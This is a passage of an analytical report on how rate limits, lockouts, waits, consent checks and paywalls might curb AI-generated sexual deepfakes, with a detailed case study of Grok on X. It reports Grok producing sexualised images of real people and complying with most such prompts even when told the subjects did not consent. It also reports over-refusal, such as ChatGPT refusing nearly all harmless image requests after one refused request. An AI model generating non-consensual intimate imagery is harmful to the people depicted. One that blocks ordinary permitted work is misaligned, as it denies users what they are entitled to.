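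Even then, the effect of the delay could not be fully separated from the effect of the message, because reading any message takes time. Participants in the 30-second trial spent an average of 56 seconds on the page. An unexplained delay may also make people wonder whether someone is checking their request, and so act partly as a message about surveillance.

Some evidence suggests that extra effort can discourage use even without a moral message. After Britain introduced age checks on pornography sites, some young adults in *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults' Psychosexual Responses* reported watching less because the checks were too much trouble, though others got round them.

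### Limits on forwarding

To slow false rumours, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five others at once. The limit doesn't warn users about harm or stop anyone from forwarding the message again, so it only adds effort.

de Freitas Melo, Coimbra Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the effect with an epidemic model and data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In such a model a message spreads from user to user like an infection. The limit delayed the spread considerably but did not stop highly viral content from passing through public groups.

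A sharing limit can slow the spread of a picture without stopping it. Suppose each person who receives a picture passes it to three new people on average, and a limit cuts this to 1.5. In the tenth round of forwarding, about 58 new people receive it instead of about 59,000. But the number still grows each round, and it reaches 59,000 after about 27 rounds. The limit stops the spread only if it brings the average below one.

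A delay of a few days may be enough for a rumour before an election. A delay also helps the victim of a fake nude if she can get the picture removed in the meantime, but it doesn't protect her from the first people who see it. In a school, those may be the people whose opinion matters most to her. The WhatsApp result is also the weakest evidence in this group about behaviour, because it comes from a simulation that assumes how people respond to the limit instead of observing it.

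### Education without friction

University College Cork has developed *Deepfake/Real Harms*, an online exercise of about ten minutes that gives people a message without putting any obstacle in their way. It is built around three short stories that encourage empathy with victims, and it challenges common myths, such as the belief that fake images are harmless because they aren't real. The university presented it as a response to the Grok controversy in *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026).

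The researchers tested it in three preregistered experiments with 1,628 people, including groups with high rates of perpetration. It reduced belief in the myths and "partly reduced" people's stated intentions to watch, share or create such images. The effect on intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between one week and one month later. The summary of the experiments reports no lasting effect on intentions to create or share images, which matter more here.

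These outcomes all measure what people said they would do. Someone who has just spent ten minutes reading about victims knows which answer is expected. They also answer while calm, and Loewenstein's account of hot and cold states predicts that calm intentions will give way under anger or arousal. People's opinions of a message can also differ from its effect in use. In an earlier survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe, people rated messages about distress among the best at encouraging others to seek help. But on the dark web, those messages produced the smallest gains of the eight alternatives to the neutral text.

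Education nonetheless has an advantage over friction, because a changed attitude can affect how a person uses every tool. Someone who comes to see a fake nude as abuse might not make one even on an open-weight model at home. Friction works only on the tool that has it, but it reaches users who would never volunteer for an empathy exercise. University College Cork had tested the exercise on adults and university students and was still planning a trial in secondary schools, where much of the concern about abuse among classmates lies.

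### Repetition and leaving for other sites

The Twitter trial gives the clearest evidence that prompts become less effective with repetition. Katsaros and colleagues grouped users by the total number of prompts they received and followed each group from its first prompt to its last. At the first prompt, users who eventually received five or more cancelled their post about as often as users who received only one, roughly 11% of the time. With each further prompt, the users who received five or more became more likely to post unchanged. Since this group contains the same people throughout, the decline isn't caused by easily persuaded users dropping out.

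Habitual offenders responded to a new obstacle as readily as anyone else, which is encouraging, but their response faded within a few prompts. Still, 12.9% fewer users reached a fifth offensive reply in the prompted group than in the control group, so the prompts may have changed some people's habits even as they became easier to ignore.

On Pornhub, the response to the warning and chatbot weakened most noticeably after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that repeat visitors had got used to them, and recommend changing the content regularly. The effect of Google's new box lasted better. It took about two weeks to become statistically significant and seemed stable from week 7 until the study ended, 14 weeks after launch. But Google tracked sessions, not people, so the average could have held steady even if regular users learned to ignore the box.

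*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* reports a randomised trial on an online communication platform. Warnings about sexual predation led high-risk women to behave more cautiously for up to 12 weeks but had no effect on men. The lasting change was among people protecting themselves, so the trial offers little evidence on whether warnings deter people who harm others.

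Most of these studies also measure a single site. They estimate the simple model's *q*, the share of acts that people still complete after friction, but not *s*, the share of stopped acts that move elsewhere. The estimate of *q* was about 0.94 for Twitter's prompt and roughly 0.5 to 0.85 for the decoy warnings. The researchers could not tell whether a man who left the decoy site had closed his browser or opened a real pornography site. Google could not see searches on other engines. Twitter's main count covered only replies, so it would miss an insult that someone moved to a post of their own.

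Twitter users were probably less likely to take their abuse elsewhere than people making private sexual images would be, because someone who wants the target's followers to see an insult has few other places to post it.

Pornhub's records contain one hint about where people went. In more than a third of the sessions with a warning, the user's first search triggered it. These users mostly stayed and watched about as many videos as other warned users. Some may have settled for legal material, which in the model is displacement with an *r* near zero. But Scanlan and colleagues caution that others may have gone to another website or the dark web.

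Interviews with offenders are more discouraging. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen an online warning, and those who had seen one closed it or carried on. However, police had arrested these participants, so the interviews could not include anyone who had stopped at a warning and never offended.

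## How limits, waits and extra steps work inside image and video generators

Image and video services already have most of the tools they would need to slow abuse, because they ration computing power, sell faster access and check users' ages. Each tool burdens different people, so the comparisons below use three example users: a first-time abuser who wants one fake nude of a classmate, a repeat abuser who makes dozens a week, and an honest designer who edits photographs of clients.

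### Rate limits

A common way to program a rate limit is the "token bucket". Each account has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour until it is full. Every image uses one token, and a user with none left has to wait. Someone who starts with a full bucket can make at most *B* + *r* × *t* images in *t* hours, so *B* sets how many images a person can make in one sitting and *r* sets how many they can make over weeks.

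A generator could cap use at about ten images a day by letting each user hold up to ten tokens, using one per image and adding one every 2.4 hours. A first-time abuser would get a picture immediately and have nine tries left to improve it. A repeat abuser would need four days to make 50 pictures, which might otherwise take an afternoon. The cap limits refinement and mass production, but it doesn't stop someone who wants one image. It also restricts designers who are learning the tool. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) reports that creative workers mostly learn these tools from tutorials or by trial and error. Under this cap, ten poor drafts would end a designer's experiments for the day.

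A company could delay a new account's first image by starting the account with an empty bucket. The first token would then arrive after 2.4 hours, but every honest new user would also have to wait, and the change would not affect existing accounts.

A cap has more effect when a filter also makes people try repeatedly. *Moderator* (2024) describes a test where 32 people earned a bonus for getting prohibited images past a filter. About 65% had not succeeded after 15 attempts, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as they did without the filter. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 40% chance of getting the image, and 50 would give a 92% chance. Under the ten-a-day cap, the last of those 50 attempts would come at least four days after the first, and the user may lose interest before then.

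Usage limits restrict how often people can test the filter only if refused requests count against those limits. In May 2026 Google stopped counting failed Gemini requests against users' limits, according to Android Central's *Complaints worked* (2026). That is fairer to honest users, but if "failed" includes refused requests, people can also test the filter without using up their limit.

On 17 May 2026, Google replaced Gemini's fixed daily caps for adults with an allowance of computing power that refreshes every five hours, up to a weekly limit. Images and videos use up the allowance faster than text. The top subscription allows 80 times as much use as a free account. Subscribers complained of reaching the new limits after a handful of prompts, and Google loosened them within weeks (Quartz, 2026).

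OpenAI's image limits vary by account type. Free users have a separate limit for image creation, and ChatGPT tells them when they can try again after they reach it. The *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, as of early December 2026, doesn't give the number. For ChatGPT Edu, which is sold to universities, the University of Illinois' *generative AI, ChatGPT EDU, Licensing* quotes a June 2026 rule of three images per 24 hours, counted from the first image. Someone who makes an image at 10 a.m. can make two more before 10 a.m. the next day, when all three become available again at once rather than gradually, as they would with a token bucket.

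OpenAI introduced temporary image limits in March 2025 because demand was overwhelming its processors, as TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’* (2025) reported. In August 2026 OpenAI made text chats unlimited for free users but kept the separate image limits, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). A limit meant to save computing power may disappear when computing gets cheaper, even if abuse has not fallen.

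### Lockouts after refused requests

A lockout makes users wait after the filter refuses a request, and an escalating lockout gets longer with each refusal. If the wait starts at one minute and doubles each time, three refusals add up to seven minutes of waiting and ten add up to about 17 hours. Most of the waiting falls on people who keep trying. A first-time abuser waits one minute if the filter catches the request and not at all if it doesn't.

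Some people try again after a refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people use AI to write stories, found that 17% of sensitive prompts that followed a refusal repeated an earlier prompt within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Some of the repeats succeeded, so a lockout would have blocked attempts that worked. People who want an image of a particular person may be more persistent than people writing stories.

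How much a lockout rule burdens honest users depends on how often the filter refuses harmless requests, which differs greatly between services. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of test prompts about people, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. One prompt that Nano Banana 2 refused described a bartender who had just taken an order. If refusals were independent, someone who sent ten such prompts would have a 36% chance of at least three refusals on Nano Banana 2 and almost no chance on GPT Image 2. The prompts came from a test of stereotypes, so ordinary requests probably fail less often, but the same lockout rule would still affect honest users far more on Nano Banana 2 than on GPT Image 2.

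ChatGPT had something like an accidental lockout in November 2025. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, began 30 conversations by asking it to remove a watermark from a photograph. After refusing, ChatGPT also refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests in the same conversations, including one for a coffee cup on a table. It refused none of 40 identical requests in ten conversations that began normally. The refusal rate did not fall over time, though the longest conversation lasted only nine minutes. Someone who had made one improper request, perhaps without knowing the rule, could make almost no images in that conversation and had no countdown showing when the block would end. A deliberate lockout would at least need an expiry time that the user can see.

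OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) mentions suspending accounts for repeated biological misuse but describes no escalating penalty for people who keep asking for sexual images of others.

### Queues and confirmation screens

A queue holds a request for a set time and then carries it out. A confirmation screen makes the user decide again but takes only a second or two. A company could combine them, with a ten-minute wait followed by the question "Do you still want this edit?" A first-time abuser would have time to calm down and a chance to stop.

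A wait on every request can hold up a careful, honest user more than a prolific abuser. A designer often has to wait for each draft before starting the next, because each builds on the last, and 12 successive drafts would mean two hours of waiting. A repeat abuser can submit a batch, do something else and click through the questions later.

Some honest users may benefit from a pause. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), six designers used an AI tool whose output was delayed, broken up or ambiguous. Some used the delay to develop their own ideas, while others found it a hindrance. Six people are too few to tell which reaction is more common, and they were looking for ideas rather than trying to finish a job. Companies seem to expect customers to prefer speed. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT Images 2.5 as up to 50% faster than its predecessor, according to JOPR's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with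 faster generation and precise editing* (2026).

### Consent, identity and age checks

A consent check can require users to declare that they have permission, or require the person in the picture to prove it. OpenAI used both in its video app, Sora. At launch in 2025, it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. By March 2026, users could upload them after declaring that the people shown had consented, though OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that stricter filters applied to those requests. Making the declaration takes each of the three users one click, so it is no harder for an abuser who lies than for the designer. It may still make a first-time abuser think about consent.

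Sora also let people create a "character" from their own face and voice. They could choose who used it, withdraw permission, and see every video that included it, even other users' drafts. This would deter someone who wanted to make a video in secret. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, required users of its video model Seedance 2.0 to verify their identity before making videos of themselves, Sixth Tone reported. In February 2026, its Jimeng app stopped accepting realistic photographs of people as reference material, and two of its apps began asking users to record their own face and voice, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026).

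Comfy Org's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 Real Human Video Generation* describes how the check works in its software. The user uploads a portrait, opens a link on a phone and completes a test to show that a live person is present, which takes less than 30 seconds. ByteDance then issues an identifier for that person, which the user saves.

Proof of consent takes the designer half a minute per willing client, but it rules out a client who can't be reached or a dead relative in a family photograph. The first-time abuser would need the classmate to take part, so for covert abuse the requirement removes access instead of adding friction. Its main weakness is that the service must recognise that a picture shows a real person.

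An identity or age check takes a few minutes and is usually done once, so it adds more delay per picture for a first-time abuser making a single picture than for a repeat abuser making hundreds. However, the repeat abuser has more to lose from a ban if a new account requires new proof of identity. The checks also require honest users to give up some privacy, and adults without suitable documents may lose access.

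Age rules also vary by country. In spring 2026 Google required subscribers to its AI plans to be at least 18 in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but in most other countries the minimum was 13 or the local equivalent.

### Payment

A subscription costs the same however many images the user makes. Google's AI Pro plan cost $19.99 a month in May 2026, so a user who made one image that month paid $19.99 for it, while a user who made 200 paid about ten cents each. A subscription therefore deters first-time abusers more than repeat abusers, and also shuts out honest people who want an occasional image.

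Charging per output spreads the cost more evenly, because each clip adds to the total. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that one outside seller charges $0.30 per second for Seedance 2.0 video. At that rate, a ten-second clip would cost $3, and 50 such clips would cost $150.

Users can also pay to remove other kinds of friction. ChatGPT resets a free user's limits when that person upgrades, and Google tells Gemini users who reach a limit that they can wait or upgrade. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that Grok's image tool on X, previously free with daily limits, became available only to subscribers on 9 January 2026. A cooling-off delay would not give an angry customer time to calm down if that customer paid to skip it.

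### Waits for risky requests only

Delaying every request adds a lot of waiting at the scale of these services. JOPR estimates that OpenAI's image models produce more than 3 billion images a week. A ten-minute wait for each would total about 500 million hours a week, although people can do other things while they wait. Delaying only 1% of requests would cut the total to about 5 million hours.

To select those requests, a company can either slow every edit of an uploaded photograph of a person or slow only the edits it judges risky. The first approach requires only a classifier that recognises people, but it also delays harmless edits, such as those to holiday photos. The second delays fewer honest users but is harder. It needs no new kind of technology, because according to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT Images 2.5 already checks the uploaded picture and the written request together for malicious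 edits.

OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, with prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images. Such an image reached the user for 0.52% of the prompts, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. Those percentages would match one and four images out of about 193 prompts, and OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's system card doesn't include a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

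Stricter safeguards block more unsafe images but also refuse more harmless requests. When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the share of test conversations without an unsafe image from 96.9% to 97.5%, but lowered the share without a needless refusal from 89.9% to 83.0%.

In this invented example, the filter lets through 1 million edits of photographs of people, 2,000 of them abusive, and a wait stops 20% of the abusive edits it applies to. The first percentage after each classifier is the share of abusive edits it flags, and the second is the share of honest edits it wrongly flags.

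| Who has to wait | Abusive edits delayed | Honest edits delayed | Abusive edits prevented | Honest delays per abusive edit prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 998,000 | 400 | 2,495 |
| Broad classifier (95%, 20%) | 1,900 | 199,600 | 380 | 525 |
| Medium classifier (80%, 5%) | 1,600 | 49,900 | 320 | 156 |
| Narrow classifier (40%, 0.5%) | 800 | 4,990 | 160 | 31 |

The medium classifier keeps 80% of the benefit of a universal wait and delays only 5% of honest edits. Yet about 97% of the edits it flags are honest, because abuse is rare. Refusing every flagged edit would deny 49,900 honest users their picture, while a ten-minute wait would still let them all get it. A classifier that is too inaccurate for a filter may therefore be accurate enough for a delay. Targeted waits are best used for requests that look too risky to grant at once but not risky enough to refuse.

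Whether a ten-minute delay is justified is a value judgement. With the medium classifier, honest users wait a combined 26 hours for each abusive image prevented. Many people would accept that to spare someone a fake nude, but perhaps not to prevent a mildly mocking edit. The calculation counts only delays and leaves out honest users who give up.

A targeted wait does not delay an abusive edit that the classifier wrongly scores as safe. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* found that people abusing Grok used highly repetitive commands that a platform could easily detect. Fontana and colleagues describe harder cases, in which the request looks harmless on its own. Some users will find ways round any of these mechanisms, so the miss rate will probably rise after launch.

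Kamachee and colleagues argue that imperfect barriers still help, noting that many of the people responsible are teenagers with little technical skill. They also cite a finding that removing pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The parallel is loose because a would-be pirate can buy the same film legally, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legitimate alternative.

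### A trial a company could run

A company could test a targeted wait by randomly assigning it to some users, much as Prichard and colleagues did with warnings on their decoy site. The trial would cover edits to photographs of people that the classifier flags but the company currently allows. Anything involving an apparent child would stay blocked for everyone. One group would get the picture immediately, as now, while the other would wait ten minutes and then have to confirm the request. The trial would not increase the risk to anyone in a photograph.

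The company should assign accounts rather than individual requests to the two groups. Otherwise the same person might wait for one edit and not for the next, and could resubmit until a request went through without a delay.

Reviewers who don't know which group a user was in would then judge the photograph, the request and the result together. They should count abusive images over at least a month, to catch edits that users only postponed. They can't always tell whether the person shown consented. If they mistake some consensual edits for abuse, and the wait deters those edits, the trial will overstate how much abuse the wait prevented.

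The company also has to measure abuse as a share of the original requests, not the completed ones. Suppose each group starts with 10,000 flagged requests. Without a wait, 300 of them (3%) end in an abusive image. With a wait, 240 do, but many honest users also give up, and only 7,240 requests are completed. Abuse has fallen to 2.4% of the original requests, but dividing by completed requests would give 3.3% and make it look as if abuse had risen.

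Detecting that fall takes a large trial. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real, the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.024 × 0.976) ÷ 0.006² ≈ 11,400

The first bracket reflects the significance level and the 80% power, the second reflects the random variation in the two groups, and 0.006 is the difference to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

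This treats every request as independent, but one person's requests tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average number of requests per account and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With five requests per account and *ρ* = 0.3, each group needs about 25,000 requests from 5,000 accounts. It would need more if a few accounts made most of the requests. That is plausible, because the Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the Grok abuse. A major service could probably still collect enough requests quickly.

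No company or research group appears to have published such a trial as of December 2026. The closest recent experiment is *Who Thinks First?* (2026), which tested an AI tool that unlocked its generative features as users worked on a task. A comparison group waited about as long for the same features. People who had to work first later submitted more prompts than those who only waited. The experiment measured effort rather than abuse, but its design shows how to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of what people do while they wait.

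### What the company's records would miss

The company's logs can't show whether someone who abandoned an edit made the picture elsewhere, or whether anyone shared a finished picture outside the service.

A follow-up panel could fill some of these gaps. The company, or preferably an independent research team, would invite adults from both groups to report which other generators they used over the next few months, or to install software that records their visits to them. If the group with the wait used other generators more, the difference would be an estimate of how much use the wait displaced to them.

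A panel of ordinary users would have to be very large to show whether a wait pushes people to other tools. Suppose 3% of users would have made an abusive image and the wait stops a fifth of them. Even if everyone it stopped went elsewhere, the share of panel members using another tool for abuse might rise only from 5% to 5.6%. Detecting that rise takes about 22,000 people per group.

A better panel would consist of people who had made abusive requests before the trial began. Choosing them by their earlier behaviour keeps the two groups comparable, whereas choosing people who gave up during the wait would not. Suppose 30% of the panel would make another abusive image during the trial if there were no wait, the wait again stops a fifth of them, and 30% of the panel already use other tools for abuse. If everyone the wait stopped switched to other tools, the share using those tools for abuse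 could rise to 36%, and the trial would need about 960 people per group to detect the increase. If only half of them switched, it would need about 3,800 per group.

People with something to hide may refuse to join the panel or may lie. Randomised response helps reduce lying. Each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a six and truthfully on any other number, so a "yes" reveals nothing certain about anyone. If a share *y* of the panel answers "yes", the true share is estimated as (*y* − 1/6) ÷ (5/6). With 30% saying "yes", the estimate is 16%. The added randomness requires a larger panel, and the technique can't correct for people who refuse to take part.

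A company could test the wait without volunteers by introducing it in randomly chosen regions and comparing visits to nudification sites there and elsewhere. The data would include people who would never join a panel, but one company's wait might stop too few users to visibly change a whole region's traffic.

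## The Grok image tool on X before and after its paywall

Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, X removed almost all the friction from making a sexualised picture of a stranger, then restored some of it. Outsiders could count the pictures because Grok posted them publicly. This makes the episode a natural experiment on a real image generator, but a messy one, because several other things changed in the same three weeks.

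| Date | What changed on X |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anyone could ask Grok's public account to edit a picture, free, within a daily limit |
| By 29 December | A button let users edit a posted picture with one click |
| 31 December | Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers |
| 14–15 January | X announced a filter on edits of real people into revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers too, and kept the paywall |

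Only the button and the paywall changed how much effort or money it took to make a picture. Musk's post added publicity, and the filter was meant to remove access. Governments were reacting at the same time. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies online platforms, lists a French investigation on 2 January and a British one on 12 January, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

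### Counting the images

Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose 14-fold, from about 35,000 to about 490,000. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, for these totals.

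Four counts of the sexualised share followed, and they range from 41% to 85%.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
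| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify each picture and then checked 100 by hand. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and reviewed a selection themselves. The third estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), also relied on an AI tool. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by Oh, an independent deepfake researcher.

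Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The New York Times counted only women and calls its estimate conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, included men and children, and treated any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so a user's own beach photograph could count.

The estimates are closer as hourly rates. Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The New York Times estimate of 1.8 million over nine days works out at about 8,300 an hour, and the Center's 3 million over 11 days at about 11,400. Oh's figure may be too low. If 6,700 images were 85% of the output, Grok posted a total of about 7,900 images an hour, but the average from Tweet Binder's data is about 20,400. Either she measured a quiet day or her method missed many posts.

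None of the four counts measures how many people had consented. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether a picture was sexualised before Grok edited it. Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was often missing. About 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. But these figures cover every mention of Grok, including ordinary questions. The Google model recognised public figures in only 6% of the images, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

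The Center also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in its sample of 20,000, and extrapolated to a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Oh also found that the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Even if each site averaged 79, together they produced only about 395 an hour, or 6% of Oh's figure for Grok. Grok's images can't mostly have replaced images from those sites unless the sites had just lost more than nine-tenths of their output. Most of the surge was probably additional images, much as gas suicide in the 1920s and 1930s mostly added deaths instead of replacing older methods. The comparison leaves out private nudification apps, whose images outsiders can't count.

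### What set off the surge

Earlier in December, users could already get a free edit by tagging Grok, but its output then was a small fraction of what followed. The millions of images came after the button made editing easier and Musk's post showed the feature to a huge audience, so low effort alone did not produce them.

Comparing the two totals gives a rough idea of whether the button or Musk's post mattered more. The Center counted 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January, and the New York Times counted 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. The difference suggests about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The other seven days in the earlier nine-day period would then have averaged only about 16,000. On these figures, output rose about sixfold when the button arrived and about fivefold again after Musk's post. However, the two organisations counted separately,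 and an error of about 4% in either total would erase the difference. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that output had probably begun to climb before Musk's post.

Easy editing probably also made the publicity more effective. Someone who saw the joke could copy it within a minute, and Grok posted the copy where other people might see it and try it too. If a craze for edited pictures spreads like the forwarded messages in the WhatsApp model, friction that discourages enough imitators could end the craze rather than just shrink it. Nobody appears to have measured how much people imitated each other on X, so this is a guess.

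### Why daily limits did so little

The free tool already had daily rate limits, which Bloomberg Law mentions without giving the number. Grok still posted almost half a million images a day under those limits.

Bouchaud's sample suggests why. About 8,500 users requested its 20,000 images, an average of 2.4 each over eight days. A daily cap has no effect on someone who makes two or three pictures in a week. But the average understates how much each person made, because the sample missed most of the images Grok posted in that period. Some users may have reached the cap every day without appearing in the sample more than once or twice.

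Even a strict cap on each user would probably have done little to limit the total, because the volume in a craze comes largely from the number of people taking part. With a limit of ten images a day, about 49,000 people could have made the entire daily average of 490,000. AI Forensics puts X's audience at more than 500 million, so those people would be about one user in 10,000.

### The fall implied by the paywall

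The paywall required users to pay before making their first image. A subscription cost $8 a month, and users who had not paid got a message inviting them to subscribe, as 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* describes. Verified accounts made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Verification on X usually comes with a paid subscription, so these figures are a reasonable estimate of the share of images made by paying users.

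If paying users carried on as before and everyone else stopped, output would fall to 22% of what it would otherwise have been, so *q* for Grok's public account would be 0.22 in the simple model. That 78% drop would be far larger than the effect of Twitter's prompt on offensive replies, and larger than the effect of any of the warnings on the decoy pornography site.

The calculation doesn't depend on how popular the craze was on a given day, because a general loss of interest would reduce paid and unpaid requests together. Simply comparing the number of images before and after the paywall would overstate the paywall's effect if interest also fell.

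But the assumption that paying users changed nothing is doubtful. Some free users probably subscribed to keep the feature. If these new subscribers made a tenth as many images as all free users had before, total output would be 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.1, or about 30% of its former level. Existing subscribers might have made more images, on behalf of friends who couldn't, or fewer, because there were fewer new ones to imitate and the police were taking an interest. The 22% also covers images of every kind, and paying users may have made more or less than 22% of the abusive ones. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

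A direct count would be better than this calculation, and one may exist. *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, a short news summary from The Gentle Light, attributes to Oh a count of roughly 1,500 harmful images per hour after the paywall. That is 22% of her earlier figure of 6,700, almost exactly what the calculation predicts. The summary gives no date or method for the count, so the match could be a coincidence.

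According to the same summary, harmful images were then about 60% of Grok's public output, down from 85%. If the two counts are accurate, harmless images fell only from about 1,200 an hour to 1,000, while harmful ones fell by more than three-quarters. A paywall should have reduced both by similar proportions unless free users were making most of the harmful images. Something besides the price may therefore have discouraged abuse.

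### Other causes of the decline

The clearest sign of another cause is that the content of the images changed. About half of the images in AI Forensics' first sample showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. X had introduced the paywall by then but had not yet announced the filter.

The paywall alone could explain this only if paying users had been making very different images from free users. If only 10% of paying users' images had shown minimal attire all along, about 61% of free users' images would have had to show it for the average to be 50%. No published data rule this out, but St. Clair's account makes it less likely, as do the subscribers 404 Media found still requesting such images. AI Forensics concludes that X had put some safeguards in place, and X may have switched them on before announcing them.

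This makes it hard to say how much the paywall achieved. Suppose it cut total output to 22% of its earlier level and other causes cut the sexualised share from 50% to 10%. Sexualised images would then fall to 4.4% of their earlier level, a drop of about 96 percentage points. The paywall would account for 78 of those points if it came first, but about 16 if the other causes did. The data don't show which came first, and in practice the causes overlapped.

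Fear and embarrassment could also have reduced the sexualised share. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The French investigation had begun the day before, and victims were objecting publicly. Users who had thought of the pictures as a joke had new reasons to reconsider, whether or not they paid. Others may have become bored with making bikini pictures.

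Paying users could help separate these causes, because the paywall did not change what they could do. If their sexualised images fell by half between 8 and 13 January, that fall would be due to causes other than the paywall, such as fear, boredom and early safeguards. If images from all users fell by a larger proportion, the difference could be attributed to the paywall. Economists used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study gun waiting periods. It requires daily counts for paying and free accounts. AI Forensics' brief gives only their shares, but X could do the calculation from its own records.

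After the paywall, people could still make pictures free on Grok's own site and app. Matthews (2026), a reporter at the Washington Times, found that on 15 January free users on X could also still click on a picture and edit it with the edit button. The paywall had blocked written requests to Grok's account but left this easier method available.

The pictures on Grok's own site and app could also be much more explicit. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Those conversations are not a random sample of use there, and nobody has published how many X users moved to the site or app after 9 January. The total number of pictures Grok made may therefore have fallen by much less than the 78% recorded on the public account.

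### What continued after the filter

When X announced the filter, it referred to "revealing clothing such as bikinis", and Grok's behaviour seems to have matched that wording closely. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised images, sometimes warning it that the people shown did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama all refused the same or nearly identical prompts. These tests don't measure how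 often people asked for such images. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of them.

Fontana and colleagues provide the best measurement of what remained on the public account. X had turned down their request for data, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. They collected about 2 million conversations and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely intimate images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

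The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 65% of images and Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3% aren't comparable, so they don't show that abuse fell. The Center counted any photorealistic person in swimwear, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell.

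The figure could also be too low. Another 1,436 conversations had pictures that were no longer available, in some cases perhaps because X or the user had removed something abusive. The missing pictures could raise the rate to 5.8% at most, on the extreme assumption that every one of these conversations had contained an abusive image.

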